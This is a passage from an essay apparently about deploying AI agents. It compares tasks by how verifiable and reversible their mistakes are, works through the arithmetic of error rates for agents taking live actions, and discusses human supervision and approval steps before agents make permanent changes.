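|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem in Lean | Complete | Hardly possible, unless the statement is wrong | Very little |
| Porting a program that has good tests | Good but partial | Engineers can usually restore the old version | Little, until people rely on the new version |
| Choosing a research direction | Slow, and a matter of judgement | Wasted time and money | Partial: hard to check, but seldom dangerous |
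| Sending messages, moving money or changing records on live systems | Often none | Sometimes permanent | Close |

For work in the last row, average success rates are not very informative, and the number of actions matters a great deal. A company whose agents take a million live actions a day with 99.99% reliability will have 100 mistakes a day. The company can tolerate them if most are trivial, as a wrong turn is for a taxi, but if one in 1,000 of the mistakes is serious, it will have a serious mistake about every ten days.

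People are still involved in most of the demanding work, which fits the prediction that unsupervised use will come slowly. One engineer supervised the Bun port, and OpenAI's researchers direct their agents. But supervising an agent takes much less time than supervising a car, because an engineer can review 11 days of an agent's work afterward, using test results to decide where to look, while a safety driver has to watch every mile as it happens.

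Companies can also change the job so that an agent's work is checked before it does anything permanent. The agent can edit a copy of a database, draft a payment for somebody to approve, or run new code on an isolated machine. This makes some of the work in the last row more like the work in the second. It doesn't help when an action has to take effect immediately to be useful, as in answering a customer or stopping a cyberattack in progress. In those cases an agent, like a car, has to be right the first time.
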